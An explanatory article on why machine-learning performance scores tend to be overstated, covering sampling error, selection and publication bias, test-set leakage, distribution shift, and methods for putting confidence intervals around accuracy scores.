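# Overoptimism in machine-learning performance estimates: sampling variability, selection and test-set reuse

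## What a test score estimates

Overoptimism in machine learning is the systematic overstatement of how well models perform. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, such as a classifier that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased or a language model that answers exam questions. To test a model, its developers run it on cases with known answers and count how many it gets right. The count covers a limited number of cases, but people nearly always want to know how the model will do on similar cases in general. The test score differs from this general performance by chance. Whether reported scores also tend to be too high depends on how people used the scores before reporting one.

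*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, describes an evaluation result as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (a benchmark is a shared set of test cases with a scoring rule) and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

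### Population, true performance and observed score

The population is all the cases that a claim about a model covers. An item is a single test case, such as a question, an image or a patient. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) uses the eligible voters of the United States as an example of a population. A proper sample would come from picking one voter uniformly at random from the entire electorate, then picking again in the same way, regardless of earlier picks. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

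Random sampling is often difficult in practice. Voters may be unreachable or decline to respond, and some populations are hard to define, such as spoken English sentences, an example from Hardt and Recht. For language-model benchmarks, the population is usually hypothetical. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks the analyst to assume that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". That assumption is often doubtful. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets. In such cases the population is, at best, the items that the same collection process would produce if it continued indefinitely, and that may not be the population anyone cares about.

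Write $f$ for the model, $X$ for a case, $Y$ for its correct answer, and $s(f(X),Y)$ for the score on that case, which is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. True performance is the average score over the whole population:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[s(f(X),Y)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expectation, an average that weights each case by how often it turns up. Nobody can compute $R(f)$ directly, because nobody has the whole population. What people can compute is the observed score, the average over the $n$ items in the test set:

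$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(f(x_i),y_i)$$

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the same pair of definitions in terms of error, so lower numbers are better. An accuracy of 80% is an error rate of 20%, and the argument is the same for either measure.

An average benchmark score can estimate two quantities, which readers easily confuse. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", meaning performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", meaning performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to include. NIST notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, two models may differ significantly in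 benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. True performance, in the sense of $R(f)$, means generalized performance.

### Training, validation and test sets

Developers normally divide their data into three parts. A fitting procedure adjusts the model until it makes few errors on the training set. The developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and settle choices such as its architecture or how long to train it. They use the test set only at the end, to compute the score they report. A holdout set is any data withheld from training and used only for evaluation. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

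*Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the reason for withholding data with an extreme case, a model that only stores every training example with its answer. If no two inputs are alike, the model scores 100% on the training set by looking up the answers. It can only guess on new inputs, which gives 50% accuracy on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Most models are less extreme but have the same kind of problem. The fitting procedure selected the model because it did well on the training examples, so its score on them is poor evidence of how it will do on others.

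The validation set has a milder form of the same defect, since the developers kept the version that scored best on it. And what makes a set of items a test set is how people use it, whatever the file is called. Zhang and colleagues teach with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures that comes with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and they tell the reader that they will use the test images for validation. From that point on the collection has no test set. (Where data are too scarce to divide, cross-validation lets the same items take turns at training and testing.)

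### Bias, variance and standard error

An estimator is a rule for turning data into a guess at an unknown quantity. The observed score is an estimator of true performance. A single result may be lucky or unlucky, so we judge the rule by the guesses it would give if we applied it repeatedly to fresh data.

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of exactly 80%. Ten teams each draw their own 100 items from the population and score the same, unchanged model. They might get these percentages:

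83, 78, 80, 86, 75, 81, 77, 84, 73, 82

The teams test the same model on different items, and the gap between each team's score and 80 is that team's sampling error, which is plus three points for the first team and minus seven for the lowest-scoring team. The bias of the estimator is the average sampling error over endless repetitions. These ten scores average 79.9, but with more and more teams the average would settle at 80, so the bias is zero. The variance measures scatter as the average squared distance of the scores from their long-run average. Its square root is the standard error, which is in percentage points and gives the typical size of a sampling error. For this model and 100 items, the standard error is four points, and it shrinks as the test set grows.

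An estimate can have low bias without low variance, and the reverse. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%. Testing it on a single item would give a score of either 0% or 100%. Over many repetitions those scores would average 80%, so the method is unbiased but almost useless. Reporting 85% every time without running the model would have no variance but a bias of five percentage points.

Language models add another source of chance, because many generate answers partly at random and can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller therefore splits the score on each question into the model's average score on that question and a random remainder. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores shrinks the remainder, but doesn't reduce the chance variation from which questions ended up in the test.

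### Why a score from a fixed model is unbiased

The proof is short. Pick one item at random from the population. The model's expected score on it is $R(f)$, by definition. The same holds for every other item in the test set, and so for their average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{R}(f)\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[s(f(X_i),Y_i)\right] = \frac{1}{n}\cdot n\,R(f) = R(f)$$

All of this treats $f$ as fixed while the items vary. According to lecture slides from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, the items must be independent draws from the population, and the model must have been chosen independently of them. If someone picked the model after seeing how it did on these items, a different draw might have led to a different model, and replacing each expected score with $R(f)$ is no longer valid.

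That derivation does not require the items to be independent of one another, but dependence between them affects how much the score varies. MGSM, a multilingual test of grade-school mathematics, has 2,500 items made from 250 problems that each appear in several languages. A model that cannot solve a problem in one language will often fail it in another. The score is still right on average, but it varies more from one draw of problems to another than a score on 2,500 unrelated problems would. Miller gives a corrected standard error for such cases.

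A model with a true accuracy of 80% scores above 80 on about 46% of 100-item test sets, below 80 on about 44%, and exactly 80 on the remaining 10%. It scores 85 or more on about 13% of them, and 75 or less on about another 13%. The split is less even when the true accuracy is near 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 99% gets a perfect score on 37% of 100-item test sets and falls below 99 on only 26%. But the low scores miss by more, so the average is still 99. A test score is unbiased in the sense that its average equals the true accuracy. It is also too high about as often as it is too low, except when the true accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

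Sampling error alone therefore cannot make published scores generally too high. Something has to favour high errors over low ones, and this commonly happens in three ways. Someone may score several models and report the highest number, which introduces the upward bias known as the winner's curse. Researchers or journals may publish good scores and leave poor ones unpublished. Developers may also change a model in response to its test score and then retest it on the same items, a practice called adaptive reuse. In the example of the ten teams, each team followed an unbiased procedure, but if only the 86 is published, readers will overrate the model by six points, even if nobody cheated or made an arithmetic mistake.

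### Problems that a larger test set does not cure

Testing on more items reduces sampling error. As $n$ grows, the observed score converges to the model's average score on the population the items came from, under the scoring rule in use. Sometimes that average is disappointing or is the wrong quantity to measure, and testing on more items then only makes the estimate of it more precise. Four problems of this kind are easy to mistake for sampling error.

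Overfitting happens when a model fits the noise in its training data, meaning accidental patterns that do not recur elsewhere. Hardt and Recht call the difference between a model's error on the population and its error on the training data the generalization gap. A model with 99% training accuracy and 80% true accuracy has a gap of 19 points, and a proper test set of any size will put its accuracy somewhere around 80%. Here the test is doing its job, and the misleading number is the training score. (A small gap is no proof of quality either. As Hardt and Recht remark, a model that always outputs 0 generalises perfectly and is almost always useless.)

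Leakage occurs when training and test data are not kept separate. In the simplest case, the test items or their answers get into the training set, and the model can then recall what it should have had to work out. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list, showed 648 affected papers across 30 scientific fields as of May 2024. The problem persists in language models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that widely used programming benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a different one.

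*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) demonstrates this more directly in a study of four base models, which are language models that their developers have not yet trained into assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a test question. They counted another item as leaked only if the model then reproduced that item's full question and reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and it dropped from first of the four to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The size of ERNIE's fall makes the original 85.2 very hard to believe, but 68.6 is not an estimate of its true performance either. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved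 some leaked items unaided, and it may also be too lenient, because a model can benefit from items it saw in training without ever reciting them.

Distribution shift means that a model is used on a different population from the one that supplied its test items. Zhang and colleagues recall a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease mainly of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without detecting the disease. A test set from the same collection would also have shown near-perfect accuracy, and including ten times as many students would have made that estimate more precise. The score would have been correct for a population of sick patients and healthy students, but doctors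 would not be using the test on that population.

The remaining problem is that a test can measure the wrong thing. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure its construct validity, and Bean and colleagues apply the concept to benchmarks. They found that 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review require answers in a specific format. Models can find the format itself difficult, so a model may solve the problem and still lose the mark. They also discuss a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. Candidates sit AIME without calculators, so the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on those questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, even if the benchmark included more past papers.

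## How far a score on fresh data can stray by chance

If a test is free of leakage, distribution shift and other problems that more items cannot fix, its score is right on average, but any single score can still be off by several points. For accuracy, the typical gap between the score and the true value depends only on the true accuracy and the number of items.

### The standard error of an accuracy

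A model with true accuracy $p$ scores 1 on a random item with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its average score is $p$. Squaring changes neither 0 nor 1, so the average squared score is also $p$. Variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, so the variance of the score on one item is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$.

Now take $n$ independent items. The number of right answers, $K$, follows the binomial distribution:

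$$P(K=k) = \binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The part after the bracket is the probability of one particular sequence of $k$ right and $n-k$ wrong answers, and the bracket counts how many such sequences there are. Variances of independent quantities add up, so $K$ has variance $np(1-p)$. The observed score is $K/n$, and dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. That leaves a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, and the standard error is its square root:

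$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In percentage points, this gives:

| Items | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 80% | True accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is four percentage points with 100 items, two with 400 and one with 1,600.

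The true accuracy $p$ is unknown before the test, but $p(1-p)$ is at most 1/4, which it reaches at $p = 0.5$. Zhang and colleagues use this bound to show that 2,500 items guarantee a standard error of at most one percentage point for any model. In a reasonably large test, about 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, and keeping two standard errors within one point takes 10,000 items. Many popular machine-learning test sets have about that many, but some language-model tests are far smaller. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a standard error of four points for a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems.

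Running the model on the same 164 problems again and again helps less than one might hope. Let $q$ be the model's probability of solving a given problem on one attempt, which is near 1 for easy problems and near 0 for hard ones. The variance of a single attempt then splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}\left[q(1-q)\right]$$

Rerunning the model shrinks only the second part, the model's own randomness. On one code benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that the first part made up between 59% and 95% of the total variance, depending on the model. At those shares, even unlimited reruns would only reduce a standard error of four points to between 3.1 and 3.9.

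The square-root formula also leaves out anything that affects all the items at once, so it understates the uncertainty in a language model's score. That score depends on how the tester words the prompt, which model grades the answers, and how much randomness the settings allow. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the variance from these choices does not shrink with more items. It cites 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues in which variation in computing infrastructure alone gave accuracies a standard deviation of up to nine points, even with the randomness setting at zero.

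### Lucky scores and the chance level

The binomial distribution also gives the probability of a particular stroke of luck. The 13% chance that a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores at least 85% on 100 items, for instance, comes from adding up the probabilities of 85 to 100 right answers:

$$\sum_{k=85}^{100}\binom{100}{k}0.8^k\,0.2^{100-k} \approx 0.13$$

With 500 items, the probability of scoring at least 85% drops to about 0.2%.

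A classifier that answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a fair coin scores 70% or better on a 20-item test 5.8% of the time. There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers, and 60,460 of them contain at least 14 right answers.

Guessing by coin flip averages 50% on a two-way classification test, but it scores above 50% on 41% of 20-item tests and 46% of 100-item tests. Knowing only that a classifier scored above 50% is therefore almost no evidence of skill, however large the test, even though people often treat 50% as the score to beat. A larger test does limit how far above 50% a score is likely to land by chance.

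Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, demonstrated this for neuroscientists who use classifiers to decode brain signals. They generated 100 sets of random numbers, gave the entries arbitrary labels, and let three common types of classifier try to learn the labels. There was nothing to learn, yet with fewer than 100 samples some accuracies still reached 70%. The same thing happened with real brain recordings from the moments before a stimulus appeared, when the signal could not contain any information about it. (They scored the classifiers by cross-validation, which brings some errors of its own in small samples.)

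Combrisson and Jerbi propose replacing 50% with a threshold that guessing would exceed less than 5% of the time. For two classes, the threshold is 70% with 20 samples, 58% with 100, 56% with 200 and 53.6% with 500. A score must exceed the threshold to be significant. With 20 samples, 14 correct is exactly 70%, and guessing does at least that well 5.8% of the time, so the lowest significant score is 15. They also describe a permutation test. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and checks how often the shuffled data give a score as high as the real one. This takes much more computing but doesn't assume that the number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution.

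The binomial threshold is still in use. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* applied it to classifiers of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain, and found that the classifiers did no better than chance on external samples. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task*, a 2026 study of brain–computer interfaces, uses it too. But passing the threshold shows little about how accurate a classifier is. One that gets 15 out of 20 right is probably better than a coin toss, but its true accuracy could easily be 60% or 85%.

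### Hoeffding's inequality

The rule that about 95% of scores lie within two standard errors comes from the normal approximation: for large $n$, the binomial distribution is close to a bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, avoids that approximation and holds for every $n$. It has two conditions. The quantities in the sum must be independent, and each must lie within a known range. If the $i$-th always lies between $a_i$ and $b_i$, and $S_n$ is their sum, then in the two-sided form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives,

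$$P\left(|S_n-\mathbb{E}[S_n]|\geq t\right)\leq 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i-a_i)^2}\right)$$

Every item score lies between 0 and 1, so the sum in the denominator is $n$. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the average score is an error of $n\varepsilon$ in the total. Substituting $t = n\varepsilon$ gives

$$P\left(|\hat{R}(f)-R(f)|\geq\varepsilon\right)\leq 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

This covers tests that award partial credit as well as tests that mark answers right or wrong, but not tests whose items depend on one another. For example, MGSM's 2,500 items are versions of 250 problems. If a model got either every version of a problem right or every version wrong, the test would be no more informative than one with 250 items.

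How many items does it take to be 95% confident that the score is within two points of the truth? Set the right-hand side to 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.02:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.02^2} = \frac{3.689}{0.0008} \approx 4{,}612$$

Under the normal approximation, a score falls within two percentage points of the true accuracy 95% of the time if 1.96 standard errors equal two points, so $n = 1.96^2\,p(1-p)/0.02^2$. This gives 2,401 items for a model with a true accuracy of 50% and 1,537 for one at 80%. Hoeffding's inequality gives about twice as many in the first case and three times as many in the second.

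Part of the gap arises because the bound depends only on the endpoints of the ranges, as the abstract of *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1994), a reprint of the original paper, makes clear. The bound therefore ignores that scores vary less for a model with 80% accuracy than for a coin. But it is loose even for a coin. With 2,401 items, it allows a 29% chance of an error of two percentage points or more, when the real probability is about 5%. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Talagrand inserted "certain missing factors" into two of them.

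Zhang and colleagues calculate that Hoeffding's inequality requires roughly 15,000 items for a margin of error of one point instead of two. They use the one-sided form, which lacks the leading 2 and limits errors in one direction only. Limiting errors in both directions takes 18,445 items. The normal approximation is usually good enough for planning an ordinary test. The inequality is mainly useful in proofs, which need a bound that holds for every model and every test size.

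### A depression study that separated training size from test size

In 2018, 49 teams competed to build classifiers that could distinguish people with major depression from healthy people using brain scans. The classifiers were between 60% and 65% accurate on a large, independent test set, although many smaller studies had reported 80% or more. In *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) used the competition's data to test whether sample size could explain such a difference.

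The study included 934 patients and 934 controls. A linear support-vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups with a flat boundary, reached an accuracy of 61% on the full data. The researchers then imitated small studies by drawing 1,000 random subsamples at each size from 4 to 150 people, with equal numbers of patients and controls. They measured accuracy in each subsample by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each person in turn with a model trained on all the others. The accuracies ranged from 10% to 95% with 20 people, and from 35% to 81% with 100 people.

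In that design a small study has both a small training set and a small test set, and either could be the cause, so the researchers varied one at a time. First they trained classifiers on subsamples of different sizes and tested each one on 300 people. Classifiers trained on 20 people scored between 32% and 69%, and those trained on 100 people scored between 51% and 70%. Small training sets produced some bad classifiers, but these scored low on the large test set, and none of the very high scores appeared.

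Then they trained a single classifier on 1,254 people and left it unchanged while they varied the test set, drawing 1,000 random subsamples of each size from 300 other people. They did the same with a dummy classifier that ignored the scans and guessed. The lowest and highest accuracies were as follows:

| People in the test set | Trained classifier | Guessing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% to 100% | 10% to 100% |
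| 20 | 35% to 95% | 15% to 85% |
| 50 | 48% to 88% | 32% to 70% |
| 100 | 51% to 79% | 39% to 63% |
| 150 | 56% to 75% | 40% to 59% |

These are the extremes of a thousand draws, so a typical small study would not be that far off. Flint and colleagues estimated that the probability of reaching at least 70% accuracy was 30% for tests of 20 people and 13% for tests of 100. The second figure looks too high for a classifier they describe as 61% accurate. By the binomial formula, such a classifier would reach 70% on about 28% of 20-person tests but only 4% of 100-person tests. The main reason for the discrepancy is that the pool of 300 people was itself a finite sample and happened to be easier to classify, so the subsamples averaged about 66%.

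The scatter is close to what the formula predicts. For an accuracy of 66%, the formula gives a standard error of 10.6 points with 20 people and 4.7 with 100, and the study found standard deviations of 10 and 4. The lower figure at 100 people is expected because two subsamples of 100 from a pool of 300 share a third of their members on average, so they differ less than two fresh samples would.

Greater similarity among patients in small samples, which researchers had offered as another explanation for the high accuracies of small studies, cannot explain the scatter here. A small study may recruit everyone at one site, from a narrow age range and under strict criteria, and a uniform group may be easier to classify. But Flint and colleagues picked their subsamples at random from one pool, so the small ones were not systematically more uniform than the large ones. Nor could similarity have affected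 the guessing classifier, which used no information about the patients. The pattern also recurred with 48 other combinations of classifier and data preparation. Similarity among patients may still have raised the accuracy of some published studies, but tests on a few dozen people would produce very high scores without it.

Larger samples have continued to give modest results. *From multivariate methods to an AI ecosystem* cites an analysis of structural brain scans from more than 3,400 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Accuracies were only 50% to 60% across the conditions that researchers tried to classify. Besides small test sets, leakage is another possible source of error. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) argue that it has distorted the pooled results of studies that use brain scans to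 predict whether treatment for depression will work.

### Whether unbiased scores can be overoptimistic

The chance variation described so far does not amount to overoptimism if the model is fixed and its score is reported whatever it turns out to be. An unbiased score from a small test can be too high or too low. Flint and colleagues call the effect symmetrical, and in their experiment the trained classifier averaged 66% or 67% at every test size in the table. If a thousand groups had each tested it on 20 people and published the result, the average of their scores would have been much the same as the average from a thousand larger studies.

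In published studies compiled by Neuhaus and Popescu and cited by Flint and colleagues, accuracy tended to fall as sample size rose, with a correlation of −0.32 for depression and similar values for schizophrenia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Sampling error alone cannot produce that trend, and Flint and colleagues point to publication bias, since low scores are less likely to be published.

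But the damage such a filter can do depends on the size of the tests. Suppose journals accepted only accuracies of 70% or more, and many groups tested a classifier with a true accuracy of 61%. The scores published from 20-person tests would average 74%, which is 13 points too high. With 10,000-person tests, the standard error would be half a point, so practically none of the groups would reach 70%.

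## Putting an interval around a single score

A score of 97% looks the same in a results table whether it comes from 30 items or 10,000, although a score from 30 items could easily be several points too high. A confidence interval shows the difference by giving a range of values for the true performance, computed from the same answers as the score. The usual methods apply to one fixed model whose score will be reported whatever it turns out to be. They don't account for variation between training runs, and they aren't valid for a model chosen because it had the highest score.

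### What 95% confidence means

Suppose many teams test the same model, each on its own random sample of items, and each computes a 95% confidence interval by the same method. If the method works, about 95% of the intervals will contain the model's true performance. The actual share that contain it is called the method's coverage, and it can be well below 95%.

The 95% is how often the method's intervals contain the true accuracy over many samples, which is not necessarily the probability that one particular interval contains it. Suppose a classifier answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin and happens to get 15 out of 20 right. A good method gives a 95% interval of 53% to 89%. Since we know the classifier is flipping a coin, we know its true accuracy is 50%, so the probability that this interval contains it is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM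 Evals*, note that people commonly misread the 95% as the probability for a particular interval.

If a model is tested twice on large test sets of equal size, the second score falls outside the first score's 95% confidence interval about 17% of the time, not 5%, because the second test has sampling error of its own. The interval also covers only sampling error, not problems such as leakage.

### Five methods applied to 29 right answers out of 30

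Write $k$ for the number of right answers among $n$ independent items and $\hat{p} = k/n$ for the observed accuracy. The normal interval, or Wald interval, puts $\hat{p}$ into the standard error formula in place of the unknown true accuracy and goes 1.96 standard errors either way:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 29 out of 30, the standard error is 3.3 points and the interval runs from 90.2% to 103.1%. Cutting it off at 100% would remove the impossible values, but the lower end would still be too high. A model with a true accuracy of 85% gets at least 29 out of 30 right almost 5% of the time, so the interval should not exclude 85%. It does because a lucky score raises $\hat{p}$ and also shrinks the estimated standard error. For 30 out of 30, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%.

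The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error at each candidate value of the true accuracy $p$. It keeps every $p$ that lies within $z = 1.96$ standard errors of the observed score:

$$|\hat{p}-p| \leq z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

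The Wilson interval for 29 correct answers out of 30 is 83.3% to 99.4%. Its midpoint is the accuracy one would get after adding about two right and two wrong answers to the data. The Agresti–Coull interval actually adds these answers and then applies the normal formula. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, prefers it for its simplicity, although here it gives 81.6% to 100.7%, so the upper limit has to be capped at 100%.

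The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself, with no bell curve. Its lower end $p_L$ is the true accuracy at which a score this high or higher would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end $p_U$ is the one at which a score this low or lower would:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025$$

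For 29 right answers out of 30, the second equation reduces to $1-p_U^{30}=0.025$, which gives an upper limit of 99.9%. The first gives a lower limit of 82.8%. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true accuracy and test size. Because the count of right answers must be a whole number, coverage usually exceeds 95%, and the intervals are somewhat wider than necessary.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that says how plausible each true accuracy was before the test. The Beta(1, 1) prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Multiplying it by the probability of the observed answers, which is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, gives the posterior distribution:

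$$p \mid \text{data} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\ 1+n-k)$$

The interval, called a credible interval, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution. For 29 out of 30, the posterior is Beta(30, 2) and the interval is 83.3% to 99.2%. If we accept the prior, we can say that the true accuracy lies inside this interval with 95% probability, which we cannot say of a confidence interval.

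The bootstrap replaces formulas with computing:

1. Draw $n$ items at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items will turn up several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the score on this resample.
3. Repeat both steps many times, say 10,000.
4. Sort the 10,000 scores and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

With 29 right answers and one wrong one, 36% of the resamples leave out the wrong answer and score 100%. Only 1.7% score below 90%. The bootstrap interval is therefore 90% to 100%, nearly as optimistic as the normal one.

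| Method | 29 of 30 right | 30 of 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 90.2% to 103.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.3% to 99.4% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 82.8% to 99.9% | 88.4% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.3% to 99.2% | 88.8% to 99.9% |
| Bootstrap | 90.0% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

The bootstrap fails after a perfect score because it can only resample the cases in the test, all of which are correct. Anglin proposes adding one invented right answer and one invented wrong answer before resampling. For a score of 29 out of 30, this changes the interval to 84%–100%. The method is mainly useful for scores that have no simple interval formula, such as F1, which combines the share of positive cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Anglin simulated F1 scores where one case in ten was positive. On tests of 30 to 100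 cases, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage, while the adjusted version was almost always near 95%.

### How well the methods keep their promise

Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure coverage, or how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 artificial tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. The normal and bootstrap intervals had lower coverage than stated at every size. With 100 items, the 95% normal interval still contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage, while Clopper–Pearson intervals had higher coverage than stated. The researchers therefore advise against intervals based on the central limit theorem, such as the normal interval, for tests with fewer than a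 few hundred items.

The Bayesian method had an advantage in this experiment because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Coverage can be lower for a particular model. If the true accuracy is 98% and the test has 10 items, the uniform-prior interval contains the true accuracy only 82% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also ran versions in which the models were better or worse than the prior assumed, and Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal interval.

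Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a harder test. Seven of its twelve artificial models had a true accuracy of at most 10% or at least 90%, where the normal interval is at its worst. Arawjo also drew small random subsets from real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The coverage of 95% intervals was as follows:

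| Items | Normal, artificial | Bootstrap, artificial | Wilson, artificial | Normal, real | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

These are averages, and the normal interval can perform far worse at a particular accuracy and test size. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, Anglin estimated the interval's coverage at 66% with 20 items and 40% with 10. Most of the failures come from perfect scores. Such a model gets all 20 items right 36% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%. Wilson intervals also have low coverage in some cases, but the lowest Anglin estimated was 89%, with 11 items and the same true accuracy.

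Miller makes the case for the method that Bowyer and colleagues attack. Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, so that a reader can multiply it by 1.96 to get an interval. The calculation also works for partial credit. If $s_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average, then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

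Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages over a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues, for their part, accept the normal interval for tests with thousands of items and decline to name an exact size at which it becomes safe. So the two papers disagree only about smaller tests, and the size of the disagreement is easy to work out:

| Items | 80% right: normal | 80% right: Wilson | 95% right: normal | 95% right: Wilson |
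|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.2% to 87.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% | 90.7% to 99.3% | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| 300 | 75.5% to 84.5% | 75.1% to 84.1% | 92.5% to 97.5% | 91.9% to 96.9% |
| 1,000 | 77.5% to 82.5% | 77.4% to 82.4% | 93.6% to 96.4% | 93.5% to 96.2% |

On HumanEval, one of Miller's examples, the normal and Wilson intervals differ by 0.8 points at each end for a model that solves 137 of the 164 problems, which would rarely change a conclusion. The choice matters with a few dozen items, and on somewhat larger tests when the model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. The Wilson interval takes no extra work and is at least as good at every size, so there is little reason to use the normal one for right-or-wrong items. The Wilson formula does not apply to partial credit, for which Arawjo recommends computing the interval on a stretched scale that keeps it between 0 and 1. This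 method held 95% coverage with 15 or more items.

The relevant number of items, $n$, can be much smaller than the size of the test set. To estimate the share of tumours a classifier finds, a tester can use only the scans that contain a tumour. If 30 of 2,000 scans do, $n$ is 30.

### Several questions on one passage, several scans of one patient

All five methods assume that the items are independent, which fails when a reading test asks ten questions about the same passage or a medical test set includes several scans of one patient. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. The clustered standard error first adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster and only then squares them:

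$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Deviations in the same direction reinforce each other inside the bracket, and unrelated ones tend to cancel out.

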